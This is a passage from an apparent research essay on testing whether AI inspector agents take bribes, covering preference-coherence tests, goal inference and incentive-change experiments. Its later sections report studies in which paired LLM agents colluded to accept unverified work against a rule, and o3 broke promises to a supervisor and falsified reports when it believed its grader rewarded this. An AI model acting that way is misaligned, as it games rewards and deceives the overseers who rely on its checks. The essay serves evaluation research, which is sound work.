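| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.998, 0.997 | 0.843, 0.871 | not tested |
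| GPT-4o | 1.000, 0.994 | 1.000, 0.996 | 0.999, 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000, 0.999 | 1.000, 0.994 | 1.000, 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953, 0.968 | 0.853, 0.936 | 0.841, 0.756 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980, 0.994 | 0.902, 0.916 | 0.739, 0.889 |

Among the newer models, the larger ones were almost perfectly consistent in every format, but the two small ones became much less consistent when the format changed. A weak inspector may therefore fail the test because of the question format.

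Scores from different tests are hard to compare. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) examined an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices among three goods. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP, and the average index was 0.870, well below the human scores that Chen and colleagues reported. The paper also cites evidence that the index is highly sensitive to how researchers design the measurement. An evaluator should compare an inspector with people and random choosers who did the same tasks, rather than with a fixed pass mark.

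Training Chronos-2, a model that forecasts series of numbers, on simulated buyers who all satisfied GARP reduced its error in predicting the real people's next choice by 31%, and its error over longer periods by 17 to 18%. Even choosers who fail GARP can therefore be consistent enough for the theory to help predict what they do.

Andrews proposes using 1 minus the index as a penalty when training language models, since it can be computed without humans judging the answers. Training an inspector this way would need care, because if it sold passage at erratic prices, the penalty could teach it to sell at one steady price.

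### Utilities fitted to forced choices

Other researchers ask models to choose between two outcomes instead of using budget lines. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) did this with 510 outcomes and fitted a utility to each, so that the larger the gap between two utilities, the more likely the model is to choose the outcome with the higher one. They concluded that language models have coherent values, and that these are more coherent in larger models.

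In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a harder test of this. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A model then chose between each version and 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. The resulting curves closely resemble acceptance curves, with better versions of an outcome in place of larger bribes. A coherent model should never pick an outcome less often as it improves.

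| Model | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | Curves that never fall, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, which is evidence against the claim that larger models are more coherent. Reasoning before answering helped every model in the table except GLM-4.5. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time on average, so the failures don't come from an inability to tell which version is better.

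The measure is strict, however, because a single small dip fails a curve, and most curves did rise overall. A version of GLM-4.5 without the usual later training scored only 10.1%, although its curves were among the closest to a steady rise. Ajayi and colleagues calculated its shares from the model's internal probabilities, so even a tiny dip counted. A model can also score well by being insensitive, because a flat curve never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average curve was notably flat. An inspector that refuses everything would have a perfect score.

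Buchanan and Foster found that models chose more consistently when the questions were simpler. They asked twelve models to choose between investments that differed only in average return and risk. The models always favored an investment that was better on both counts. If a model preferred investment 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, it almost always preferred 1 to 3. Scores on this test ranged from 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.000 for four models. But given two identical investments, most models strongly favored one position in the list. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse also shifted the odds between the other two.

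Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking is fairly stable while the strength of its preferences is not, which affects choices only when the options are close in value. An inspector faces such a choice when an offer is near its reservation bribe. If β is 0.5 and listing "accept" first multiplies the odds of acceptance by e (about 2.7), the reservation bribe drops by half a point. An evaluator can cancel this bias by running every offer in both orders and averaging the log-odds, as Buchanan and Foster did.

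*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a single payoff that adds money to an item's value can reproduce a model's judgments of offers that pair an item with a price. The judgments were not consistent. The payoff vx + y for the ten-bag inspector has the same form, so an evaluator should check that it fits the inspector's choices before reading v as a price.

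Coherent choices also may not carry over into other behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models that predicted 94% of further choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that the best entry would bring about an outcome the model ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. A plain appeal for effort won 77% of comparisons, so the models were able to do better work. An inspector might likewise choose a bribe when offered the choice, yet search just as carefully when promised the same reward for a careless search.

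### How much the wording matters

GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices became less consistent when prices were reworded, even though the budget lines stayed the same. When Chen and colleagues wrote prices as the points needed for one unit, instead of the units that one point buys, the model's average consistency index fell from 0.998 to 0.901 for decisions about risk and from 0.997 to 0.698 for decisions about sharing. People's scores also fell, but by less.

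The role given to a model may matter too, although the evidence conflicts. Wang and colleagues assigned their models various ages, genders and occupations, and none of these changed the efficiency index. But Andrews cites a study by Wen (2025) in which expert roles such as "economist" made violations of GARP much more common. Wang and colleagues also found that roles often changed what the models preferred, so a role can change how large a side payment an inspector would accept even if its choices remain consistent. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) similarly found that a model's ranking of countries depends on the setting in which it is deployed.

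The answers a test allows can create a preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compares answers with and without a neutral option, and attributes the ranking of countries that appears without one largely to the forced-choice format. An inspector that must either accept or refuse may seem willing to take a large enough payment, when it would have referred the case to a supervisor if that had been an option.

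Abels and colleagues found that preferences measured with 15 standard economic questionnaires did not reliably predict how AI models played games, but a model of behavior fitted to one game did help predict play in the others. These findings favor testing an inspector in its own job. An evaluator should use the inspector's real prompt and word each offer in several ways. Andrews would count contradictions between paraphrases as violations, which is sensible for an inspector because traders choose the wording of their offers and can keep trying until one works.

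## Why choices alone cannot settle the question

Revealed-preference tests assume that an inspector chooses what it values most, apart from some noise. Without that assumption, an evaluator can't infer the inspector's payoff from any number of choices. An inspector that lets someone through for a small side payment may value the money highly, or it may want something else and be bad at getting it.

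### Goals and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior reveals little about an agent's preferences when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. They were writing about machines that learn what people want by watching them, but the proof applies to any agent.

They divide an agent into a payoff R, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a payoff into behavior. The planner contains all the agent's skill, bias and error. Together they produce the agent's policy π, a complete account of what it does in every situation:

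π = p(R)

An observer sees only the agent's policy. The proof assumes the observer already knows all of it, including what the agent would do in situations that have never come up, so further observation can't help.

For any policy and any payoff, there is a planner that turns that payoff into that policy. One such planner produces the policy whatever payoff it receives. No behavior therefore rules out any payoff. An inspector that takes every bribe might value refusing bribes above all else but have a planner that makes it accept them anyway.

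The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. No pair of planner and payoff can be much simpler than the policy it produces, because running the planner on the payoff is itself a way of writing the policy down. Three rather empty pairs come close to this minimum:

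- a planner that always produces π, with a payoff of zero for everything
- a planner that picks the action with the highest payoff, with a payoff of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that picks the action with the lowest payoff, with that same payoff reversed

A sensible explanation of a person's behavior is probably longer than an empty one, because it has to specify the size of every bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but do not prove it. They point out that people from different cultures explain the same behavior differently, and that people change their minds about which choices are rational. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, a preference for simplicity favors the empty explanations over the sensible one. Simplicity also can't distinguish an explanation from one that reverses both the planner and the payoff, since the reversal leaves the behavior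 unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length.

A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could contrive a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. The result holds for languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take few instructions.

### Three explanations of one acceptance

If a search is worth 2.95 points and the checkpoint agent refuses offers of 1 and 2 points but accepts 3, at least three explanations fit its choices.

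| Explanation | How the inspector chooses | What it values |
|---|---|---|
| Competent and self-interested | It picks the option it values most. | Points |
| Reversed | It picks the option it values least. | Having fewer points |
| Fixed rule | It accepts 3 points or more and otherwise searches. | Nothing |

Raising the fine for contraband could distinguish a self-interested inspector from one following a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the fine, but some fixed rules do. For example, "Accept if the offer is at least pF − (1 − p)s" matches the self-interested inspector's choices at every fine and every probability.

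If the explanations predict the same choices in every possible case, the principal has little reason to care which is true. The functional definition of corruption groups the reversed inspector with the self-interested one because both consistently act to get points. This grouping is a stipulation that the choices alone can't establish.

Beliefs cause a more practical problem. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls a confident opponent, Bob. She may call because she wants to win money and judges the odds from the cards. Or she may call because she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the one hand that beats hers.

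In the Sheriff example, an inspector's choice to accept 2 points is similarly ambiguous. If the inspector cares only about its own points, accepting makes sense when it puts the chance of contraband at 71% at most. If it also counts a loss of 2 points to the principal for each illegal cargo it passes, the limit is about 56%. A selfish inspector that puts the chance at 65% and a more dutiful one that puts it at 50% would both accept. If the true figure is 85%, both have misjudged the cargo, but only the selfish one has ignored the principal's losses.

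### Money pumps

An evaluator could rule out many of these explanations if capable agents had to be coherent. The main argument that they must be coherent is the money pump, which Gustafsson describes in *Money-Pump Arguments* for an agent whose preferences form a cycle. Suppose an inspector has time to search only one bag, and prefers searching the red bag to the blue, the blue to the green, and the green to the red. It starts with the red bag, swaps it for the green, and swaps the green for the blue. It then gives up a point to swap the blue for the red, so it ends with the bag it started with and one point less.

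The ten-bag inspector that failed GARP loses points in much the same way. It scored 9 points by searching eight bags in case A and two in case B, but would have scored 12 by searching two in case A and eight in case B. Andrews describes indices that measure how much money an adversary could extract from an agent with such preferences. Unlike Afriat's efficiency index, they are above zero exactly when GARP fails.

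*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes the money pump as one of many results that point to the same requirements. Supporters of this view expect a capable agent, which doesn't waste resources, to behave as if it were maximizing expected utility. The essay adds that consistency doesn't determine what an agent should prefer.

### The objection that any behavior is coherent

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes an objection by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, that any history of behavior is consistent with coherence because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others. The customs agent that always takes 1 point and always refuses 3 would be coherent if it valued doing that. Giving a payoff of 1 to whatever the policy does makes any policy coherent in the same way.

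One reply is that the trick works only if utility can depend on the agent's own actions or its whole history. If utility depends only on results, such as points earned and contraband missed, the customs agent does contradict itself. But this reply needs a reason why the agent should care only about results. Training may provide one, since a process that rewards good results will tend to weed out agents that give up points only to end up where they started. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, but such a force does not guarantee that any particular inspector is already goal-directed.

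The objection means that calling an inspector "incoherent" is meaningless until the evaluator specifies what the inspector's payoff may depend on. An inspector's choices can violate GARP only because the test limits the payoff to inspections and points. A report that calls an inspector incoherent should therefore state which payoffs it rules out.

### The objection that the theorems prove less

Elliott Thornley's objection concerns the theorems themselves.

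The best-known of these theorems, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, states that an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms. It includes nothing about exploitation or loss. The complete class theorem does show that some strategies are worse than others, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.

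Defenders reply that the conditional result still matters: if an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, it either maximizes expected utility or follows a strategy that another strategy beats. *Money-Pump Arguments* also argues for completeness itself. The dispute is therefore largely about whether an agent can safely have incomplete preferences.

An inspector with incomplete preferences might be unable to rank a bribe against a search. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent inspector would accept as soon as the trader added a point. An inspector with incomplete preferences might refuse 1 point, accept 6, and choose arbitrarily in between. Its acceptance curve would be flat in the middle, which an evaluator could mistake for confusion.

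Such a gap could also explain the ten-bag inspector's choices. It may have been unable to rank eight searches with 2 points against two searches with 8 points, and so chose arbitrarily. An agent can avoid the resulting losses by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, the inspector would not have chosen two searches with 7 points after turning down two searches with 8. But it would have to remember the earlier offer, which it can't do if the evaluator uses a fresh copy for each case. A GARP failure across fresh copies therefore rules out a complete and stable ranking, but the inspector may still have stable values with gaps in them.

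### What an evaluator has to assume

People constantly judge each other's motives, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and observation alone can't supply them. An evaluator needs such assumptions too, and each way of narrowing the possible explanations has a drawback.

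An evaluator can exclude invented payoffs by fixing a short list in advance, but the inspector's real payoff may not be on it. The list also doesn't exclude the reversed inspector unless the evaluator assumes that inspectors try to raise their payoffs.

Measuring beliefs separately would distinguish the selfish inspector that thinks contraband 65% likely from the dutiful one that thinks it 50% likely. An evaluator would have to trust the inspector's answers, but could at least check whether they are coherent, though coherent answers can still be false. Andrews bases one such check on the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no combination of bets at those odds guarantees a loss. If an inspector gives a 70% chance that a bag holds contraband and a 50% chance that it doesn't, someone betting against both statements makes a certain profit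 of 0.1 points per point staked.

Andrews also describes a test by Echenique and Saito that infers beliefs and values together. The agent repeatedly divides a budget between claims that pay out in different circumstances, such as one that pays if the bag holds contraband and one that pays if it's clean. The test shows whether a single belief and a single risk-averse or risk-neutral utility function could explain all the choices. Andrews found no study that had run it on a language model. The test doesn't rely on stated beliefs, but it requires assuming that the agent combines beliefs and values in the standard way.

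Observing the inspector in many environments helps most if we already know it chooses well. Observing an agent in every possible environment determines its payoff, apart from scale and starting point, if the agent is known to be perfectly rational, but not if its rationality is unknown, because the planner could then explain every new choice. More cases still make crude explanations harder to maintain, especially when they come from experiments that vary the payment.

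The remaining option is to state an assumption about rationality explicitly. The noisy-choice model, for example, assumes that errors are random, and it fails if they all go the same way. Suppose an inspector wants only points but believes the chance of contraband is 60% when it is 85%. It will sell passage for 1.2 points, although a search is actually worth 2.95. An evaluator who assumed accurate beliefs and random errors would wrongly conclude that the inspector dislikes searching enough to give up 1.75 points to avoid it, when it only underestimates the chance of contraband.

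Looking inside the agent could help. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice, one that estimates her chances from the cards and one that estimates them from Bob's behavior. The code reveals her motive even though both programs make the same call. But this works only if the variable names are accurate, and a neural network's internal states have no names.

### Scoring how well a payoff predicts behavior

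With a list of payoffs and an assumption about errors, an evaluator can measure how well each payoff predicts the inspector's choices. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a score for this, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior.

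The score compares two predictions of the agent's behavior. One assumes that the agent picks at random. The other assumes that it pursues a given payoff with some degree of competence, and is otherwise as random as possible. For an inspector that makes one decision per case, the second prediction is the noisy-choice formula, written for any number of actions:

P_k(action) = e^(k × expected payoff of the action) / the sum of the same expression over all actions

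where k measures competence. At k = 0, the inspector chooses at random, and as k grows, it almost always picks the better option. The score is

MEG = the highest value, over all k, of the average of [log P_k(action taken) − log(1/n)]

where n is the number of options. With two options and natural logarithms, MEG runs from 0, when the payoff predicts no better than chance, to 0.69, when it predicts every choice with certainty.

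Suppose an inspector in the Sheriff example receives offers of 2 and 4 points equally often. The chance of contraband is 85% either way, and the inspector accepts 2 points in 20% of runs and 4 points in 80%. Fitting k separately for each payoff gives these results:

| Payoff | Predicted acceptance of 2 points | Predicted acceptance of 4 points | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | 21% | 81% | 0.19 |
| Relative | 17% | 54% | 0.12 |
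| Role, with a loss of 2 per illegal cargo passed | 29% | 44% | 0.05 |

The inspector's own payoff predicts its choices best. The role payoff predicts them poorly because its reservation bribe is 4.65 points, yet the inspector usually accepts 4. If the inspector had orders to refuse payments, this pattern would be evidence of corruption. For noisy choices, the maximum is only 0.19 out of a possible 0.69, so much of the inspector's behavior remains unpredictable even under the best payoff on the list.

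MEG has the same problem with the reversed inspector. Because k can be negative, an agent that reliably minimizes a payoff scores as high as one that maximizes it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving the score a minus sign when the agent does worse than chance. That would label the two inspectors differently, but it would do so by assuming that agents try to do well.

The score also depends on what the payoff may include. If it can include the inspector's own actions, every inspector that never varies its choices gets the maximum score, because any behavior maximizes some utility function. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend measuring goals over other variables, which for an inspector could be points and missed contraband. If the inspector's real goal involves something the evaluator didn't measure, the score may be misleadingly low. A payoff the inspector can't affect always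 scores zero, so a payment that arrives whatever the inspector decides can't count as its goal.

False beliefs can also lower the score. The formula calculates expected payoffs using the evaluator's probabilities, so an inspector that wants points but badly misjudges the cargo may seem to care little about points. If the inspector's stated probabilities are trustworthy, the evaluator can use them to recalculate the score.

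MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG only on small simulated grids, where an agent tried to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The score fell towards zero as the agent's moves became more random. It also fell as the goal became easier to reach, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. Similarly, if an inspector were offered only enormous bribes, we would learn little from its choices about how closely it weighs a bribe against a search, since many different payoffs would lead it to accept.

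## Changing the incentive to find the motive

An inspector that passes cargo to get a payment should stop when passing it no longer brings the payment. In an incentive-change test, the evaluator alters or removes the payment, keeps the rest of the case the same and checks whether the decision changes. The test can distinguish between inspectors that behaved identically under the original payment.

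*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. In one example, a mouse is on the middle one of three squares, with a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the mouse wants cheese and learns that an experimenter has reversed the odds, it will start going left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it doesn't adapt when the pipe gets wider.

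The inspector has to know that the incentive has changed. If an evaluator canceled the payments without telling it, even a completely selfish inspector would keep agreeing to take them.

Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat whose heater starts cooling the room. The thermostat goes on switching as before, although designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. By their definition, the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, but the thermostat alone is not. Similarly, a policy that no longer learns after training is generally an agent only when considered together with its training process. A language model's weights don't normally change while it is in use, but the model can read in its prompt that payments have stopped and act differently. If it understands the notice and still accepts, it may be like the thermostat, still behaving as past rewards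 shaped it to but not pursuing any reward now.

### Referees who keep every bribe

Economists have used changes in incentives to separate greed from gratitude in people. Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen (2019), in *Bribery*, had two participants compete for a prize while a third, the referee, picked the winner. The competitors could send the referee money. In one version, the referee kept only the winner's bribe, and in another, the referee kept both bribes whatever the decision.

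Bribes distorted the referees' decisions only in the version where they kept just the winner's bribe. A further experiment at a market in India confirmed the result. Grateful referees would have favored generous competitors in both versions, so the researchers concluded that greed, not reciprocity, had swayed the referees.

The same change works at a checkpoint. Suppose a search is worth 2.95 points to the inspector and a trader offers 4.

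| Rule | Value of passing the cargo | Value of searching it |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector gets the payment only if it passes the cargo | 4 | 2.95 |
| The inspector gets the payment either way | 4 | 6.95 |

An inspector that wants points should pass the cargo under the first rule and search it under the second. Under the second rule, the size of the payment makes no difference because the inspector receives it whether or not it searches the cargo. An inspector that returns favors may pass the cargo under both rules. The evaluator should also rule out future offers, as in the expected-value test. The leaders in the shared-pool games played under the second rule, yet some of them still gave smaller fines to members who had paid them.

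### Gifts from an interested party

Malmendier and Schmidt (2017), in *You Owe Me*, found that gratitude, or something like it, can strongly influence decisions. Their participants chose between two producers' products on behalf of a client. One producer could give the decision maker a small gift, which the decision maker kept regardless of the choice. Recipients strongly favored the giver, even at the client's expense and even though they knew why the producer had given the gift. When the producer could have given a gift but didn't, decision makers turned against that producer. Disclosing the gifts or limiting their size did little to reduce their effect.

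The referees who kept both bribes showed no such favoritism, possibly because both competitors could pay the referee, who might then have felt obliged to each. In the gift experiments, only one side could create an obligation. An AI inspector usually deals with one trader at a time, which is closer to the gift experiments, so an evaluator shouldn't use the referee experiment to rule out reciprocity.

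To test an inspector for gratitude, an evaluator needs three traders with equally suspicious cargoes. One has already given the inspector 3 points, one had no opportunity to give anything, and one could have given points but didn't. Suppose the inspector searches them in 30%, 50% and 80% of runs, respectively. Comparing only the first and third traders would suggest that the gift lowered the search rate by 50 percentage points. With the second trader as the baseline, the gift lowered it by only 20 percentage points, and the other 30 were a penalty for not giving. The evaluator should also run a version in which the principal gives the inspector the 3 points, to check that the inspector isn't just more lenient when it has more points.

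### Estimates made before and after the offer

A payment can also change what an inspector believes. *Bribing the Self* (2020), by Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, studies advisers who earn a commission for recommending one option. Some learned about the commission before they evaluated the options and others only afterwards. Both groups knew about it before they made a recommendation, so they had the same money at stake. The advisers who learned about the commission first gave more biased advice. They seem to have persuaded themselves that the option that paid them was better, which was harder for advisers who had already formed an opinion.

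Bias of this sort can defeat the expected-value test, which takes the inspector's stated probability as given. Suppose an inspector gains 4 points for finding contraband and loses 3 for a needless search. If it examines the shipping papers before hearing of any payment, it puts the chance of contraband at 70%, so a search is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.9 points. If it hears about the payment first, it puts the chance at 50%, and a search is worth only 0.5 points. The payment caused the inspector to underestimate the chance of contraband, but by the second estimate, selling passage for 1 point looks like a sensible choice based on an honest mistake.

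An evaluator can check for this by having half of an inspector's copies write down their estimates before reading about the payment, and the other half afterwards. The prompt can explain that a lottery decided which traders would offer payments, so that the offer itself isn't evidence of contraband. The two groups' decisions could also differ because a model sticks to a figure it has already written. The evaluator can measure that effect by repeating the comparison with an irrelevant fact, such as the trader's address, in place of the payment.

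### Acceptance after the reward stopped

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, removed an incentive from language models that had already learned to break a rule. In each of a series of episodes, two agents running on the same model checked a computer program for bugs, exchanged evidence and decided whether to accept each other's result. The rule allowed an agent to accept only if it had received the other's complete log, which was 2,000 to 24,000 characters long. Each agent could send only two messages of 200 characters, so the rule required both agents to reject every result.

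The rewards favored acceptance. An agent earned 10 points if its verdict matched the true quality of the other agent's work, and another 10 if the other agent correctly judged the first agent's work. Fresh agents rejected each other's summaries at first, but over time many pairs started to accept them, which Cahyono calls collusion. After a pair's second episode of mutual acceptance, Cahyono saved its history and resumed it under various conditions, so that every comparison started from the same history. Each model contributed 15 histories. The table shows how often both agents accepted unverified work afterwards.

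| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with an unexplained penalty of 10 points for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
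| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pairs that never had a reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agents kept accepting side payments after the notice, when there were no more points to earn, so the pursuit of points doesn't explain those acceptances. The instruction to maximize reward was still in their prompts, but removing it from GPT-6-Luna's prompts made no real difference, and pairs still accepted in 59% of episodes.

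The penalty should also have discouraged an agent that wanted points. If the other agent's work is correct with probability r, accepting it earns 10r − 10 on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − r), so accepting is never better. An agent might still have accepted so that its partner would keep accepting its work in return. That motive disappears once rewards stop, so the notice is a cleaner test than the penalty.

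Random error doesn't fit either, since it should also have produced some mutual acceptances among pairs without a memory or without a history of rewards. The agents also weren't just repeating their earlier verdicts. Cahyono cut some histories off before the first mutual acceptance, so they contained mostly rejections, and changed the rule to allow acceptance based on a summary. The agents then accepted in 88 of their first 90 verdicts.

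Loyalty to the partner is also an unlikely explanation. When Cahyono stopped the reward and replaced one agent with a fresh copy, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, but the remaining agent accepted it in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. In another trial with GPT-6-Luna, one agent admitted that its work might be wrong and asked its partner to accept it as a return favor. The partner accepted the wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases.

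The agents' behavior looks most like a learned convention that a summary is good enough. Pairs adopted it while acceptance was rewarded and kept following it when the reward ended. They could still recognize bad work. When Cahyono told them that complete logs could now be sent and planted faults in one agent's work, the other agent accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases for GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 for DeepSeek and 2 of 45 for Gemini. An agent that wanted points would also have rejected this work, so the result rules out blind acceptance but not greed. The evidence against greed is that pairs kept following the convention after the notice about the reward.

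The convention may have been a belief about the rules. The game had been rewarding the agents for accepting, so they could have inferred that whoever ran it didn't want them to apply the rule strictly. A small follow-up with GPT-6-Luna is consistent with this. When the agents remembered only their last five episodes, collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, and it ended completely after the third episode without a reward. Remembering unrewarded episodes in which they had still accepted wasn't enough to sustain it. If the agents misread the rule, their acceptances were closer to an honest mistake than to corruption.

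The study has one author and uses one kind of game, with 45 saved histories and 1,325 runs across the main and exploratory experiments. It includes only pairs that started colluding within ten episodes, and slower pairs might give up the habit more easily. The points came from the game, not from the agent under inspection, so they weren't bribes. The result also depends on the task. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, the agents searched databases instead of checking programs. They still colluded in 12 of 25 episodes when the reward stopped silently, but in only 1 of 25 when they were told it had stopped. This drop isn't clear evidence that the agents were seeking the payoff, because the notice also reminded them that the verification rule hadn't changed.

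In the main experiment, pairs needed a reward to begin colluding but not to continue. An incentive-change test on an experienced inspector therefore shows what sustains its behavior now, which may differ from what started it. An evaluator should run the test on both fresh copies and copies that keep their memory. If only the experienced copies keep accepting after the payment ends, their history is the cause.

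### A career offer that made models stricter

In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, Wang (2026) added an incentive instead of removing one. Nine models assisted a fictional human auditor by estimating account balances from a case file. In one case, management had set aside 850,000 dollars for customers who might not pay, while the audit team expected 1,950,000. Documents supported half of management's explanation for the difference, so the best estimate was 1,400,000. Most models got this right.

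The auditor then received a message from either the partner in charge of the audit or the client's chief financial officer. The sender called the estimate too high or too low and asked for a new estimate, without giving evidence. Some messages also hinted about the auditor's career, with the partner mentioning upcoming promotions or the financial officer mentioning a job opening at the client. Other messages had a neutral sentence of similar length about a meeting or an office move. Wang counted a model as yielding if it moved its estimate by more than $110,000 in the direction the sender wanted.

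| Result | With the neutral sentence | With the career hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model yields | 194 of 1,484 trials | 52 of 1,484 trials |
| The model lowers its estimate on request | 53 of 742 | 2 of 742 |
| The model refers the client's message to a senior colleague | 40 of 742 | 611 of 742 |

Making compliance more rewarding led the models to comply less often, whereas a model seeking the payoff would have complied more often. However, about three-quarters of the drop came from two models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B. The GPT-6 and Claude models already seldom complied, so their rate had little room to fall.

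The experiment also provides little evidence about how models respond to a payoff of their own, because the hint offered something to the human auditor and nothing to the model. It shows that the models didn't skew their estimates to help the auditor's career, but Wang doesn't establish why. The models may have applied the profession's rules, which treat a job offer from a client as a threat to the auditor's independence, or the hint may have made the sender's request look suspicious. An inspector could refuse obvious bribes for either reason and still accept one that the trader disguises as a fee.

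Who made the offer also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 escalated the matter in every trial where the hint came from the client, but never when it came from the partner. An evaluator who tested only offers from outside the organization would miss that difference.

Wang's neutral sentences are worth copying in tests of AI inspectors. For some models, the neutral sentence by itself reduced yielding. In a comparison between a message with the hint and a shorter message without it, part of that reduction would have looked like an effect of the hint.

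### Contrasting beliefs about the grader

A notice in the prompt works only if the inspector believes it, and a capable model may recognize the notice as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples. One model reasoned that it should side with users because the graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote code in the style the user preferred.

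Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model does what its developers want or what it thinks will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training. They changed what models believed by further training one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewarded one thing and the developers wanted the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described these preferences but not how AI systems behave, because a model might simply imitate the behavior described.

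Both preferences have to change together. When the team changed only one party's preference in early experiments, the models inferred the other parties' preferences from it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favored a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership would want to follow the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, an inspector that learns only that its grader rewards leniency may infer that its principal wants leniency too. The agents in Cahyono's game may have inferred this, since they had no information that the reward differed from what whoever ran the game wanted.

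The team measured the difference between the two copies as

gap = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(R) = ln(R / (1 − R))

R₁ is how often a behavior appears in the copy whose grader favors it, and R₂ is how often it appears in the other copy. A positive gap means the model shows the behavior more often when the grader favors it. The logit scale keeps differences near 0% and 100% from looking too small.

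To check the method, the team trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most comparisons. It did worst with the version trained to please users, which seemed to favor the grader slightly on three of four sets of tasks. The original model already leaned toward the grader, and this version had learned its new goal least well.

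Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its work only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
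|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In both conditions, the developers wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version followed the grader far more closely than the early one. A second task that tempted the models to falsify reports produced the same pattern. An evaluator who tested the late version only when it believed the grader wanted honesty would have seen it keep its word nearly every time.

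An evaluator could apply the method to an inspector by training one copy to believe that its grader rewards passing paid cargo while its principal wants suspicious cargo searched, and another copy to believe the reverse. Comparing the copies would show whether the inspector serves the grader or the principal. To test whether it wants the traders' points, the evaluator could instead train one copy on documents in which those points count toward the inspector's score, and another on documents in which they never count. The principal would oppose payments in both sets of documents.

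The method requires access to the model's weights, and each copy in the main experiments learned from documents totaling about 20 million tokens (word fragments). Models didn't always recall the new beliefs when those beliefs were relevant. Some other difference between the documents might also favor one party, although the team checked several such explanations and found none that accounted for the rise over training.

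### What an inspector's reasons add

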